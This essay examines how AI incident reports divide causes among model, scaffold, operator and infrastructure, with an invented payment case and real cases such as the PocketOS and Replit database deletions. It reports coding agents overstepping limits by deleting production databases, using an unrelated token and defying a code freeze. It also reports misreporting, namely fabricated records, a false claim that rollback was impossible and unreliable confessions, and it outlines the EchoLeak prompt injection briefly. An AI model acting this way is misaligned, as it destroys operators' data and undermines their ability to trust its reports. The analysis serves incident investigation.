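# Who or what caused an AI incident: how reports divide causes among model, scaffold, operator and infrastructure

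## The parts of an AI system and what it means to call one the cause

The OECD defines an AI incident, in substance, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, property damage, a breach of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Other definitions are wider. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses. After an incident, somebody usually names a cause. The company that ran the system may publish a postmortem, a written account of what happened and why. Journalists publish their own accounts, often sooner, and occasionally a regulator or outside investigator does too. These accounts can name quite different causes for the same event.

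An AI system has several parts. The model is the trained neural network, which consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold (some engineers say "harness") is the software around the model that builds its prompts, connects it to tools and carries out its actions. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the system to work, gives it permissions and oversees it. Infrastructure means the servers, networks, credentials and outside services that the system runs on or acts on. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, is sometimes also the operator. An AI agent is a model and a scaffold working together through tools, so saying "the AI agent did it" doesn't identify which of the two went wrong.

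### A payment sent twice

An invented case shows how the parts can fail together. A wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One Friday afternoon the agent instructs the bank to pay one of them €4,800. The bank makes the payment, but its confirmation is lost in a two-minute network fault. After thirty seconds without a reply, the scaffold passes the model the message "payment failed", although the outcome is still unknown. The model has a tool that lists recent transactions, but it requests the same payment again without checking them. The scaffold gives the second request a new reference number, so the bank's check for duplicates does not catch it. The wholesaler's rules require a second person to approve any payment above €1,000, but the manager who set up the agent had switched that step off to save time. The supplier receives €9,600 in total. Nobody looks at the account until Monday,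 by which time the supplier has spent the surplus.

A but-for cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

| Part | Suppose instead that | Would the second payment still have gone out? |
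|---|---|---|
| Model | the model listed recent transactions before paying again | No |
| Scaffold | the scaffold reused the first reference number, and the bank rejected the repeat | No |
| Operator | the manager left the approval step on, and the approver noticed the repeat | No |
| Infrastructure | the bank's confirmation arrived in time | No |
| Operator | somebody checked the account on Friday evening | Yes |

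Four of the answers are "no", one for each part, so the double payment has at least four but-for causes. Finding one cause does not rule out the others. The model could have checked even though the scaffold's message was false, and clearing the manager because the model erred is a logical mistake, whatever the facts. In the last row, the money would have gone out anyway, but the weekend's delay made it harder to recover. The delay is therefore a contributing factor, which is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse, whether or not the harm depended on it.

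Much depends on the entries in the middle column, and real inquiries have to guess at them. An approver who clicks through forty payments an hour might have approved this one too, which would change the operator's entry from "no" to "yes".

The test can also miss causes. Gardner, in the draft entry *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of two arsonists whose separate fires reach the same house at the same moment. The house would still burn without either one of the fires, so neither passes the test, and the house seems to have burned for no reason. The same problem arises if the payment scaffold automatically resends any failed payment after one minute unless the model has already done so. The model's request plainly moved the money, but the test no longer counts the model as a cause because the scaffold would have resent the payment anyway. A prominent remedy, which lawyers abbreviate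 to NESS, counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the harm.

The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry at an intersection. If he had not sped, he would not have reached the intersection at that moment. Lipton argues that we still would not call the speeding a cause, because it did not make a collision more likely. Similarly, a slower model might have reached the invoice after the network fault had cleared. The model's speed is then a but-for condition of the double payment, but it does not explain why the invoice was paid twice.

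An investigator can sometimes rerun a software incident, unlike a house fire. *CausalFlow* (2026) defines a step in an agent's failed run as responsible if replacing it and rerunning what follows turns the failure into a success. But a model's output has some randomness, so a second run might have succeeded with no change. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a placebo to account for this. They restore a simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, put in a corrected action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate from the correction's. If the correction leads to success in four runs of five and the original action in one of five, the correction scores 60 points rather than 80. On 62 failures that recurred reliably, the best of 13 models proposed single corrections worth 51.3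 points on average. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. Canale and Soulis caution that the score measures whether a repair works, and a repair may work at a different place from where the trouble began.

### Why people single out one cause

People rarely report four causes. They pick one or two of the conditions that mattered, call them the cause and treat the rest as background. Philosophers call this cause selection, and many of them have had a low opinion of it. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote John Stuart Mill ("The real cause, is the whole of these antecedents") and David Lewis, who spoke of "invidious discrimination". On this egalitarian view, pressing "send" and the flow of electricity to the laptop are equally causes of an email, to use an example from Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism*.

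Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, agrees that the conditions people don't select as the cause also matter, but denies that the selection is arbitrary, because it follows patterns that psychologists have mapped in experiments. When a harm needs two conditions together, people tend to call the abnormal one the cause. A condition can be abnormal because it is rare, like lightning that sets dry leaves alight, or because it breaks a rule, as when a professor takes a pen that only the office staff may take. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the abnormal condition is usually a sensible one to change. For example, a student who drank the night before a test and failed it would have escaped the F by drinking less or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but the first possibility is more useful to consider.

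In the payment case, confirmations go missing every week and engineers expect it, so the network fault doesn't stand out. The switched-off approval does, but only to someone who knows the wholesaler's rule. A reader who doesn't know the rule will find the model's repeat payment strange instead. What looks abnormal depends on how much one knows about the firm's normal operations, and outsiders know little about them. A routine condition can also still be a cause. Lipton's example is pneumonia, which is common among old people but may still be what killed Smith.

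Which cause people name also depends on the question they are asking. In an example Lipton takes from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, an Indian peasant may call drought the cause of a famine, while the World Food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood imagined a car that stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist explains that a car needs more power to climb than to run on the level, while a mechanic holds up a loose cable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* explains that these answers do not conflict, because they address different questions. If the driver could flatten hills by stamping on them, the hill would be the right cause to name.

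In the payment case, too, the choice of cause depends on its purpose. The repair team wants to prevent a recurrence, so it names the reference number, because a small change to the scaffold would prevent that whole class of error. A court looks for a breach of duty and may settle on the approval step. A newspaper names the AI because a bank's network fault is less newsworthy. All three could still agree on every row of the table.

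In *How norms make causes*, Kronfeldner (2014) amends Collingwood's account. She argues that whether people single out a condition as the cause depends less on whether they can change it than on whether they are willing to. Her main example is cancer. Into the 1980s, policy mostly blamed industry, and regulators set limits on emissions. Later, as those hazards proved hard to remove without giving up the benefits of modern life, attention moved to whether individuals kept their bodies' repair mechanisms in order. A developer who does not want to retrain a model, or a manager who does not want approvals slowing down payments, has a similar motive to treat that part of the system as fixed.

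Some choices of cause are still worse than others. If the newspaper had written that the model had the bank's confirmation and paid again anyway, that would have been false, and a difference of interest would not justify it. Misattribution means assigning an incident to a part or party in a way that the evidence does not support. Emphasizing one real but-for cause over the others is not in itself misattribution, but denying that the others were causes is.

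### Causing, being responsible and being liable

A party is responsible, in the sense Gardner prefers, if it has to answer for something that went wrong. It is liable if it owes compensation or faces punishment, which may or may not follow after it has answered. Neither always coincides with causing the harm. An employer answers for the wrongs of its employees, and an owner sometimes answers for what an animal or a machine does, whether or not they contributed anything. The wholesaler might therefore have to answer for the agent even if its manager had set everything up perfectly. The bank's network fault, by contrast, is a but-for cause, but the bank's terms of service may well rule out any claim.

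Being one of four causes is a poor defence, because Anglo-American courts commonly hold each person liable for the whole harm where several people's wrongful acts were each necessary for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later actor can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm only by acting voluntarily, with serious fault and as a responsible agent. A model fits that description badly. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter et al., 2023) holds that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything in the moral or legal sense. If that is right, the model's second request does not relieve the manager of liability.

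People can also get too much of the blame. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of responsibility: the duties of a role, causal contribution, legal liability, and moral desert of praise or blame. They warn that the nearest human operator can become a "liability sink", who absorbs blame for outputs they did not create and may not have understood. They also raise the problem of many hands, in which data suppliers, engineers, managers and regulators all contributed to a result. It may then be hard even in principle to say who should answer for it, and some escape blame while others take more than their share.

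A model that cannot be held accountable for anything may still count as an agent in a minimal sense. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. An engineer could roughly test the payment model against this definition by changing what a repeated request does, describing the change in the tool's instructions, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls AI systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals, and leaves open whether they really have any. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), a position paper, disputes even this, arguing that agents built on language models struggle to meet any standard criterion of agency.

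An incident report does not need to settle the dispute. "The model issued a second payment after an error message" describes behaviour, and a replay can test how reliably the message produces it. "The model panicked" is anthropomorphic framing, which adds a claim about an inner life that logs cannot confirm or rule out and implies that the model was the cause.

### Which records bear on which cause

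Different rows of the payment table need different evidence to test them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into three groups and pairs them with the records that could confirm them. System factors are choices in training, development and design that stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are conditions of the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose and acted. They are the causes closest to the harm, and they arise from the system and the context. The following example applies this scheme to the double payment, with some faults invented for illustration.

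| Factor | Candidate in the payment case | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System: training and feedback data | raters rewarded finishing over checking | documentation of data and feedback, change logs |
| System: learning methods | training reinforced retrying after errors | documentation of methods, access to the same model version |
| System: system prompt | no instruction for payments without a reply | the full system prompt |
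| System: scaffolding | false "payment failed" message, fresh reference number | scaffold code, its change log, logs of each component |
| Context: task definition | an order to clear all invoices by five o'clock | user prompts |
| Context: tools | payment access without approval, a bank service that did not answer | permissions and credentials, tool documentation, errors, account state |
| Context: information | no trace of the first payment in the model's input | everything the tools returned to the model |
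| Cognitive: observation | a line about late replies in the tool's instructions goes unused | reasoning traces, outputs and actions |
| Cognitive: understanding | "failed" taken as proof that no money moved | reasoning traces, outputs and actions |
| Cognitive: decision-making | paying again without considering a check | reasoning traces, outputs and actions |
| Cognitive: action execution | a repeat request that omits the first reference number | reasoning traces, outputs and actions |

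A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It is the most useful single record because it bears on all three groups, but relying on it is risky because it does not always accurately describe what produced the model's output. Ezell and colleagues add that they use psychological terms to sort behaviour, without implying that models have human-like mental states.

Their worked case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories established that the scaffold had not filtered the instructions or blocked the output, and that an attacker could place text in an inbox Copilot could read. They did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or had identified it as malicious and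 complied anyway. The two faults probably need different repairs.

The records may not last. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, longer for violations of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store neither. No single party has all the evidence, either. In the payment case, the bank has its own logs, the software vendor has the scaffold code, the developer knows how it trained the model, and only the wholesaler can show who switched off the approval step.

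The scheme covers excessive permissions, under tools, but has no heading for the people who granted them or for the quality of their supervision. Yet Ezell and colleagues cite as a model the aviation industry's classification of accident causes, which has organisational influences and unsafe supervision as two of its four levels. Sidhu and colleagues partly fill this gap by asking for investigators to have records of changes made after deployment, documented safeguards, oversight structures, and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions.

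### How a method shapes the cause it finds

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals and found that all of them rested on a complex linear accident model. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The causes that an investigation found reflected those assumptions, which is the effect the title names. Organisations then typically fixed the specific problems that investigators had identified as causes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, has published a similar complaint that accident models are rarely explicit and usually assume that one thing simply causes another.

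The newer tools for AI agents are open to the same criticism. *ReplayRCA* changes one of the agent's actions and holds the environment still during replay, so it cannot identify "the manager switched off the approval step" as a cause. Benchmarks that rely on labels are also biased. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that a program which always blames the last step of a failed run is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing test sets. Its accuracy falls to near chance on failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm. Labellers often seem to choose the act nearest the harm, which in an incident with an agent will usually be an output of the model.

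It helps to widen the search for causes before an investigation begins. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) records that the Swedish nuclear industry has used a method since the 1990s that gives equal attention to human, organisational and technical factors. For AI systems, *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the Chinese company Meituan whose failures are sorted before anyone acts on them. Model errors become training material, while defects in the written procedures, the tools or the harness go to the people who own those components. The list of possible sources of failure includes the AI judge that grades the conversations, but not the managers.

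A "root cause" is the point at which somebody stopped asking why. The second payment went out because the scaffold reported a failure. It reported a failure because a programmer had treated a missing reply as a refusal, perhaps because the bank's test service never lost a reply. Each answer is true but raises another question, so inquiries tend to stop at the first cause that someone is able and willing to fix. The term also suggests a single chain of causes, which some incidents don't have. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company said the cause may have been the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In the payment case, an inquiry that stops at the reference number will lead to a repair that prevents harm from the next lost confirmation, but the approval step will still be off and won't catch a payment to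 the wrong supplier.

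## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere. Cursor was the scaffold, PocketOS was the operator, and the infrastructure included Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Most of the public record of what the agent did comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published on X the next day.

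By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. To do that it needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The agent sent one command, volumeDelete, and Railway carried it out immediately without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which was stored on that volume.

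Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation warned that this would happen, though Crane complains that the warning was buried. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Recovery was possible because Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case a data centre fails. In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data back within 30 minutes of finding out. By Monday Crane had announced the recovery.

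### Which part did what

| Step | Part | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS keeps a token with full account access in an ordinary file | Operator, infrastructure | A token without the power to delete, or a safer place to keep it |
| The agent settles on deletion as the fix for a login problem | Model | Stopping to ask |
| The agent finds and uses a token meant for another job | Model, scaffold | Leaving the token alone, or no access to unrelated files |
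| Cursor runs the deletion command | Scaffold, perhaps operator | A hold on destructive commands until a person approves |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Infrastructure | A delay during which the customer can undo the deletion |
| The backups vanish from view | Infrastructure, operator | A recent copy with another provider |

Most of these changes would have prevented the loss or made it very small. The delay is the most dependable, because it works whoever sends the command and whatever the model, Cursor or PocketOS does. It was also easy to add. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website. Only the older route that the agent used lacked the delay, and Railway added it there within days. A confirmation prompt would have been weaker, since an agent can type "yes" as easily as a person can. Crane has therefore demanded a confirmation that an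 agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have saved nearly all the data but would not have prevented the outage.

Even the delay would not have protected the data from every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS got. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's snapshots guard against the loss of a whole volume. If the agent had emptied the tables and left the volume in place, Crane might still be working from the three-month-old copy.

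The row for Cursor is the hardest to assign. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands that would damage production systems, and he blames Cursor for their failure. But he does not report whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. If it was, the scaffold failed, but if somebody at PocketOS had turned approvals off, the operator had removed the check, as the manager did in the invented payment case.

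### The founder, the cloud company and the headlines

Crane's title blames the agent, but most of his post is about companies. He asks readers to understand the event "as a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. He stresses that he was running the most expensive model available, with explicit safety rules. He does not list PocketOS among the failures, although the company had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway. In his defence, he says Railway never warned him what the token could do.

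Railway replied the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who handles developer relations there. Cooper's first public reaction, by Crane's account, had been that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab explained that the API had always executed orders from programs that presented a valid token. He conceded that the missing delay was a gap. The backups, he wrote, had only looked unavailable, because the old route had deleted the records that pointed to them.

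Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available, though he admitted that Railway's design had made this the easiest choice. Both are partly right, because the restrictions Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, but he mentions none that limits what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains, restricted to production, could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Restricting the token to staging would have prevented that, but might have made it useless for the job PocketOS created it for.

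Cooper told ABC News that the incident involved a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. This description places the fault on the customer's side, although in the same statement he acknowledged the missing delay and said Railway had patched it. Abdelwahab remarked that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do, which treats the model's behavior as fixed. Railway has good reason to treat it that way because it cannot retrain Claude, much as Kronfeldner's account of cause selection would predict.

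Cursor and Anthropic held the best records of what the scaffold and the model had done. Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that neither company had publicly addressed its part in the deletion. ABC News had asked both for comment, and Live Science had asked Anthropic.

The headlines mostly made the agent the subject of the sentence and gave it human verbs. It "wiped" and "apologized" in Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026), and it "deleted" the data and "wrote an apology" in Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* for Euronews. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* used "deletes" and "confesses". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* added below the headline that the cloud provider "wiped" the backups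 too. The most extreme was probably Sherman's *The machines are rising … Claude AI agent deletes all company data* (2026) in the South African paper Cape Argus, which promised a "chilling admission of guilt". It ran on 6 May, more than a week after Railway had restored the data.

This framing began with Crane, who was the first to use the words "destroyed" and "confessed". Several of the articles also quote his line that this "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API", but they put it well below the headline. Incident databases later used similar wording. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, for example, cites the agent's "autonomous decision".

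Some of the coverage misstated which company is behind Cursor, the scaffold. Tech.co wrote that Anthropic operates it, which would lead readers to think that one company made both the model and the scaffold. ABC News described Cursor as Railway's code editor, so its readers would think that the scaffold and the infrastructure came from the same company.

Some reports also blamed the operator for the wrong mistake. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* said that PocketOS had been using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* blamed the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision. The agent was working in staging and reached production with a key that somebody had left accessible. Leaving the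 key there was careless, but it calls for a different remedy than deliberately granting access. A firm that has never knowingly given an agent production access could read those two articles and conclude that it is safe.

### The confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent began its answer with a profanely worded rule against guessing and wrote that it had broken it. It then quoted a rule against destructive commands, wrote "I violated every principle I was given", and listed its failings as guessing instead of verifying, acting without being asked, not understanding the action, and not reading Railway's documentation. Crane presented this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing".

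A log of the session would help check parts of the answer, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environments used the volume. Crane published the deletion command and the confession but not the log, so outsiders have to take these points on trust. They are quite likely true, but the log would be better evidence for them.

The answer is less reliable about the rules. The rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands, and git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command. The agent certainly violated the spirit of the rule, but nobody had written down the rule it is supposed to have broken. Farrant and Tech.co both left out the word "git" when they paraphrased the rule, which made it look as though PocketOS had forbidden exactly what happened. This matters for the blame because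 ignoring a clear prohibition is a worse fault than failing to extend a narrow one to an obviously similar case. In the second case, the people who wrote the rules also have something to fix.

The agent explained the deletion by writing that it had guessed only staging would be affected. If that is true, the model was trying to remove test data and was wrong about where the data lived, which is a much smaller failure than knowingly deleting a live database. But the confession is the only public evidence for this explanation, and it is weak evidence. By the time Crane asked his question, the conversation presumably contained the agent's commands, Railway's responses and the news that production data was gone. A model can write a fluent admission from that material alone, whatever had led it to send the command. Asking "why did you do it?" also prompts the agent to write about its own failings.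 If Crane had asked what was wrong with Railway's API, the agent would probably have criticized Railway just as fluently. The confession as he published it doesn't mention the token, the missing confirmation step or where the backups were.

Research on self-reports supports this caution. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind them. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report counts as introspection only if the model's actual internal state helped to cause what the report states. Otherwise the report may just mimic how people talk about themselves. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to have certain preferences and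 then asked about them in a separate conversation. The models acted on the preferences long before they could report them faithfully.

Self-reports can still have some value in principle. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain their own behaviour can come to describe it more accurately than the explanations they were trained on. But researchers had trained those models for this purpose and could check their reports against their behaviour, whereas Crane had no such check. One possible check would be to give the session's transcript to a different model and ask it to explain the deletion in the first person. If the result resembled the confession, the confession would contain nothing that only Opus 4.6 could have known. Replaying the staging task would be a better test of cause, since it would show how often the agent resorts to deletion and whether a rewritten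 rule stops it.

Why did such weak evidence lead the coverage? Mainly, I suspect most editors would admit, because it was there.

The confession was weak evidence, but it suited a news story. It was available on the first day, when there was no postmortem and neither Cursor nor Anthropic had given a competing account. It needed no technical explanation, and reporters could quote its first-person wording in a headline. Live Science led with it but cautioned further down that AI systems generate text from patterns and sometimes try to appease the user. The ICAEW, a British accountants' body, took it more literally. Its *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Cursor "swore" at Crane, although the swearing was apparently in the rule Cursor was quoting. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* was the most sceptical. Its writer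 doubted that anyone should expect a chatbot to apportion fault accurately, and added that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

### Is the model rarely the bug?

Contrary to the headlines, many engineers blamed the systems around the model rather than the model itself. In *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, a blogger named Arthur reviewed nine incidents from December 2023 to April 2026 and attributed nearly all of them to permissions, tests or design. For PocketOS, he lists the token, the missing confirmation, the backups and a suspected flaw in how Cursor summarises long conversations, and concludes that "none of the underlying failures are model failures". Madden (2026) similarly calls such losses tool failures in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on the blog of Prisma, which makes database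 tools.

The argument is right about repairs. Each of Arthur's incidents had a fix that did not need a better model, and a company can restrict a token the same day, whereas it cannot retrain Claude. But, as in the payment case, being able to fix one part does not mean the other parts did not contribute. The token made the PocketOS deletion possible, but it had presumably been in its file for some time before anything was deleted. The loss also required an agent that responded to a login problem by looking for someone else's key and destroying a volume that nobody had mentioned. Arthur's choice of cases also favors his conclusion, because it includes an expired security certificate and a faulty software update, neither of which involved a model.

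Anthropic had seen related behaviour before the incident. In its system card for Opus 4.6, the testing report released with the model, Anthropic judged the model well aligned overall but recorded an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", which it did not consider serious enough to affect the release. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as also observing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. According to The American Bazaar, the model in one case used an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that was not its own. These findings don't prove what happened on 24 April, but they make it hard to argue that the model played no part.

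Experiments allow a rough comparison of model and scaffold. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some production passwords, and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the request. The scaffold had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family as Opus 4.6, overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask. The model also mattered, since two other models overstepped less than half as often as Sonnet inside Claude Code. The operator's wording mattered too. In a smaller set of paired tests, removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised Sonnet's rate from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent.

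In a larger test, *SNARE*, the same group (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four scaffolds for a total of 10,000 runs, and about a fifth of the runs went out of bounds. The choice of scaffold accounted for 56 per cent of the explained variation between the pairings, the choice of model for 21 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 23 per cent. These results give the slogan some support, but the scaffold rankings differed between the two studies, and neither study tested Cursor or Opus 4.6. OpenHands was the safest scaffold in the first study and the worst in the second, where an average of 36 per cent of its runs went out of bounds. *SNARE* steers its runs towards scenarios that provoke overreach and counts every unrequested change in the set of files, including ones a user would have accepted, which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, these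 numbers are not yet a sound basis for ranking scaffolds.

The other problem is that the percentages describe differences between pairings and do not divide up the blame for any one deletion. If every model overstepped in exactly a fifth of runs, the choice of model would explain none of the variation, even though a model would have produced the unrequested command each time one was issued.

The model's share of the cause can vary between similar losses. In July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, a company that both supplies the agent and hosts the resulting software, deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing. Arthur concludes that the agent could write to the production database and "that is the entire incident". Replit responded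 sensibly by separating development from production. Write access explains how the deletion was possible, but not why the agent acted against a direct instruction or produced about 4,000 fake user records, which Arthur also reports. More of the cause lies with the model here than at PocketOS, where the written rule did not quite cover what the agent did. The Replit agent also wrote a confession, in which it claimed to have panicked. It told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

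At DataTalks.Club, a site that runs free data courses, the operator played the larger part in causing the loss. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described in March 2026 how Claude Code had destroyed the site's live database, including two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic snapshots. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. He had changed computers without bringing that file, so the agent had created duplicates. He then supplied the file, which also listed the live course site, and asked for a clean-up. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, and Grigorev let it go ahead because the explanation sounded logical. Amazon restored the database about a day later. The model should have noticed what was on the list, but this time someone had asked for a deletion, and he had the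 chance to read the command before it ran. Grigorev blamed the loss on his own over-reliance on the agent.

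## Faults in prompts and servers that looked like faults in the model: Claude and Grok

A developer whose own product fails can run the same model again with a different prompt or on a different server, which nobody outside PocketOS's suppliers can do for the session that deleted its database. If the fault disappears when engineers change one part and keep the weights fixed, that part was a but-for cause. Anthropic looked for causes this way in 2025 and 2026, when users complained that Claude had got worse. So did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. Both companies concluded that the weights had not caused the faults, but Anthropic had much better evidence.

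### Three server faults at once

In early August 2025 some users noticed that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. Some users suspected the company of degrading the model on purpose, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that it answered this accusation directly in its status notices. On 17 September Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in which it denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load and blamed three infrastructure faults.

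| Fault | Began | Claude models | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Servers gave high probability to words that did not belong, such as Thai in an English answer | 2 September |
| Missing words | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

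The routing fault affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request probably went to the wrong server too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

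The missing-word fault occurred in the sampling code, which is separate from the model's weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the weights produce a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling code picks one at random, mostly from the more likely ones. Anthropic spreads each model over many chips, so the sampling code has to compare probabilities held on different chips. In December 2024 engineers found that on TPUs, Google's AI chips, the most likely token was occasionally dropped from this comparison. The model calculated in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

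In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. Suppose Claude is completing "The capital of France is" and the weights give "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent. If the routine omits "Paris", the sampling code has to choose from the remaining 3 per cent, and to the user it looks as if Claude doesn't know the answer.

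The engineers ran the faulty routine on ordinary processors and got correct results, which pointed to the TPUs and their compiler. The pattern of the corrupted output is good evidence that the models' weights did not cause it. Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 have different weights, and it would be very odd for all three to start putting Thai into English answers on the same day. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google did not have this fault. An outsider could therefore have compared answers to the same prompts from Anthropic's own service and from Amazon or Google, although catching an occasional error would have taken many repetitions.

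Anthropic never reproduced the missing-word fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution. Its postmortem does not explain why servers meant for long texts answered short requests badly, or say whether they ran exactly the same weights as the other servers.

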